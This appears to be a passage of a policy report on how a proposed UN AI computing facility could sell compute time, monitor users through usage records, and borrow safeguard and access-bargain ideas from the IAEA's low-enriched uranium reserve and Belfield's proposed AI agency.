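Selling computing time to companies could help fund the UN facility. According to slides from ENCCS (2021), Sweden's competence centre for supercomputing, EuroHPC may sell companies up to 20 per cent of its computing time without peer review. The buyers may use it only for civilian purposes, and the rules exclude countries and people under an EU embargo. If the UN facility sold 20 per cent of its hours at $4 each, it would earn about $49 million a year, almost a quarter of its full yearly cost. A director short of money would want to sell more, so the charter should cap the share.

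Giving companies free computing time could take customers from businesses such as Cassava that rent out accelerators in Africa. To limit this, the facility could give free time to small local start-ups and charge profitable companies the market price.

The last question is who owns the results. EuroHPC gives free access for research whose results are openly available, and EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* requires users to acknowledge the machines in their publications. Publication is a sensible default for a UN facility too, because Mali could then use a health model developed in Senegal, for example. Patients' records and dangerous models should be exempt.

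Communities may also object to giving up control of their language data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, controls the use of its speech recordings so that Māori people benefit from them. Garrido-Merchán cites the CARE principles, which assert Indigenous communities' collective control over their data. A facility that required full openness might never receive such recordings.

### What an operator can learn without reading users' data

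The operator would know a good deal about each user before any job started. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes identity checks like those banks carry out, in which the provider verifies who owns the customer, who its key staff are and what it plans to do. While a job runs, billing records show how many accelerators it uses, for how long, how they are connected, and how much power and network capacity they take.

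These records can show whether a job matches its declared purpose. A health assistant, for example, should be busy at midday and quiet at night. If a ministry has declared a health assistant but its 300 accelerators run at full speed for three weeks and constantly exchange data, the ministry is probably training a model. The operator can see this pattern and ask about it without opening the ministry's files.

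Software can look for such patterns. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Suppose the facility runs 10,000 jobs a month, of which 1,000 are training runs, and the software classifies both training runs and other jobs correctly 95 per cent of the time. It would catch 950 training runs and miss 50, but it would also wrongly flag 450 other jobs. About a third of its alarms would be false, so an alarm would justify asking about a job but not stopping it.

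Nobody has systematically tested how well these classifiers work against users who disguise what they are doing. A user could also split a project between the UN facility and a commercial cloud, and neither operator would see the whole project. Power readings are even cruder, because operators can't use them to distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation.

Usage records also can't show what a model is learning. The speech model for emergency calls and the one for wiretapping would produce nearly identical records. To tell the models apart, someone would have to question the ministry, test the finished model or inspect some of the data.

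Confidentiality conflicts with oversight. If users hold the encryption keys and the chips hide data from the operator, a hospital's records are safer, but an interior ministry's are also harder to inspect. Usage records can be sensitive too, since a sudden rise in questions to a health assistant might reveal an outbreak before the government announces it, but the American record-keeping rule would stop the facility from deleting them all.

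A reasonable compromise would let the operator's staff see usage records but not content. If the records didn't match the declared purpose, an independent inspector could ask to see a sample of the data in the presence of the user's own staff. A government could refuse, but it would lose the computing time for that project. Inspectors would still miss some abuse, particularly by users who declared a plausible purpose and whose usage records matched it.

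### Trading access for safeguards

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, and in return they can share in peaceful nuclear technology. Some researchers want a similar bargain for AI, in which countries get chips or computing time if they accept safeguards.

The policy researcher Haydn Belfield has worked out one version in detail. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions that would grow over years or decades:

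- National regulators would require risk assessments before very large training runs, and usage reports and audits from the largest data centres.
- An International AI Agency would set common standards and monitor compliance. Like the IAEA, it would also promote access to the technology.
- Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states that the agency hadn't found compliant.
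- The United States and its allies would train frontier models together in a public-private project.

Belfield thinks the threat to withhold chips would work because chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile. He notes that each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. His scheme would leave out small-scale computing, so it would place almost no requirements on a university with 50 accelerators.

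Belfield assumes that computing power will keep driving progress in AI, and accepts that large improvements in algorithms would weaken his case. Costs have since fallen quickly, so a country without the newest accelerators can do more than it could when he wrote. He also thinks the agency would more likely consist of US allies, without China. That membership might suit a chip agreement but would be a poor basis for a UN facility.

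Gomes, who favours open-weight models with safeguards in the hardware, describes an agency that would verify how much computing a developer had used for training, the type and size of the model, whether the developer had completed safety tests, and any declared limits on use. Missing records, unexplained computing or credible reports from outsiders would lead to closer inspection.

Penalties would start with an order to fix the problem and rise to suspension of the developer's certificate. A developer that committed serious or repeated violations could lose access to shared pools of computing power. Gomes wants regional bodies, such as the African Union, to do the checks in their own regions. He worries that governments could misuse such controls against rivals or critics, so he would require several parties to approve any shutdown and make the rules expire unless members renewed them.

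A UN facility could offer a much smaller bargain, giving users accelerator-hours if they followed the rules for those hours. It would own the machines and could monitor their use, so it would not need to inspect anyone's national data centres.

### How the IAEA fixed its criteria in advance

The IAEA's reserve of low-enriched uranium, which is used to make reactor fuel, is a useful precedent because members agreed on who could have it before anyone asked for it. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, offered $50 million if governments added $100 million. Governments did so, and the IAEA's board approved the plan in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions (Horner, *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*).

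A country that can't get uranium elsewhere applies to the IAEA's director general, who decides whether the request meets the board's criteria. The table compares those criteria, which the IAEA lists on its website, with rules that a computing facility might adopt.

| What the IAEA requires | A possible rule for computing time |
|---|---|
| Exceptional circumstances have disrupted supply, and the state can't buy uranium elsewhere | For emergency hours only, the user has lost its normal supplier |
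| The latest safeguards report found no diversion of declared nuclear material | The latest yearly review found no banned use |
| The board is not considering any safeguards issue in that state | The user has corrected every breach that the panel confirmed |
| A comprehensive safeguards agreement is in place | The user has signed an agreement covering the hours it receives |
| The state pays the full cost of restocking | The user pays a set fee, which may be zero for poor countries |

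The recipient must use the uranium only for power-reactor fuel and can't enrich it further or pass it on without the IAEA's consent. A computing facility could similarly forbid users to resell their computing hours or pass them to people who hadn't accepted the rules.

Fixed criteria protect applicants from a political vote on each request, but a hostile board member could still try to use the third criterion to delay the supply by opening a safeguards issue. The computing version in the table therefore refers to confirmed breaches, not open investigations.

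Suppliers could also have undermined the guarantee. Rauf (2015) recounts that some states wanted the IAEA to get their consent before passing on uranium that came from them. The IAEA's staff objected that a country seeking help might then need approval from the government that had cut it off, and insisted on buying uranium without such conditions. This would be much harder for a computing facility, because any American export exemption would have to cover every user who met the facility's criteria.

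The uranium arrived in 2019, 13 years after the first offer. Negotiations with Kazakhstan took about three and a half of those years. A computing facility would replace its accelerators three times in 13 years, so its founders would have to agree on criteria much faster.

According to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, the plant that hosts the reserve said no country had requested any of it. The IAEA meant the reserve as a last resort, so the lack of requests isn't a failure, but it means nobody has tested the criteria in a real dispute.

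### Checking machines that others own

Inspectors cannot measure the computing in a data centre whose owner may be lying as reliably as they can weigh uranium. Ansari rates 20 possible hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones most needed for treaties are the least mature. Meters built into chips could count operations, but he cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then, chip production may be less concentrated, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to install them.

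This is a serious objection to Belfield's chip agreement, which would depend on checking data centres owned by others. It matters much less for a single UN facility, whose staff would schedule the jobs themselves. A network of national centres falls in between, because each centre would report on its own machines. The network could compare those reports with electricity use and send inspectors unannounced. Ansari argues that such systems should aim to make tampering visible, as IAEA safeguards do, because preventing it entirely is unrealistic.

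### When users depend on access every day

A power station refuels every year or two, so a dispute over uranium can last for months before anyone loses electricity, whereas an AI health assistant stops within minutes of losing its accelerators. Belfield's threat to cut off computing power is effective because users need it continuously, but for the same reason a cutoff would endanger patients. A government might also stay silent about abuses by others for fear of losing the service.

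Graduated penalties, like those for misreporting, are therefore especially important here. The facility could stop a ministry's new training jobs first and close a public service only after 90 days' notice, which should be enough time to move an open-weight model elsewhere. An operator would still need to stop a job at once if, for example, it was attacking a power grid. The panel could review that decision within a few days.

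The facility could also keep an emergency reserve, though it can't store computing time as the IAEA stores uranium. It could set aside 500 accelerators, 5 per cent of the total, and let others use them for interruptible jobs until an emergency. Those 500 would meet the midday demand of two national assistants whose normal suppliers had cut them off. In a wider cut-off like the one in June 2026, they would support only the most important services in each country.

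### Whether conditions are a new form of control

In a statement to the IAEA's board on the uranium reserve, the G-77 (2009), a large coalition of developing countries, joined China in rejecting any plan that would discourage states from building their own nuclear fuel industries. They objected that an open safeguards report could rest on allegations alone, and that a supplier could disguise a political cut-off as a technical or commercial problem. They also noted that reactors need finished fuel assemblies, which the reserve would not provide. Similarly, a ministry without engineers and data can do little with accelerator-hours.

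In November 2009, eight members of the IAEA's board, including Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, voted against a similar Russian reserve of nuclear fuel. A year later, nobody voted against the IAEA's own plan, which stated that recipients would keep the right to develop their own fuel production. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, which had opposed the Russian reserve, abstained. This assurance probably helped, but the United States had also lobbied hard and several opponents had left the board.

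The scope of the conditions matters as much as their wording. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2009 that the director general's first proposal required safeguards only on the uranium supplied. The final version requires them on all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities, a condition that excludes India. Belfield's scheme resembles the final version because a country's access to chips would depend on how it regulated its whole AI industry.

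For a UN facility, the narrower approach seems better. A government would accept rules for the computing time it received and remain free to buy its own accelerators or train its own models. Donors' researchers would follow the same rules, and recipients would need a real vote on changes to them. This would leave dangerous work outside the facility unregulated, but a few hundred thousand free hours are too small a reward to persuade a government to open its whole AI industry to inspection.

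Even fair rules would leave an imbalance that poorer states could reasonably resent. A Senegalese university would have to justify a training run that needs 700,000 hours of computing time to an international panel, while an American or Chinese company could use a hundred times as much on its own machines without asking the UN. Belfield's agency could in principle inspect those companies too, but the countries that make the chips would have to agree, and nobody else could threaten to cut off the supply of chips.
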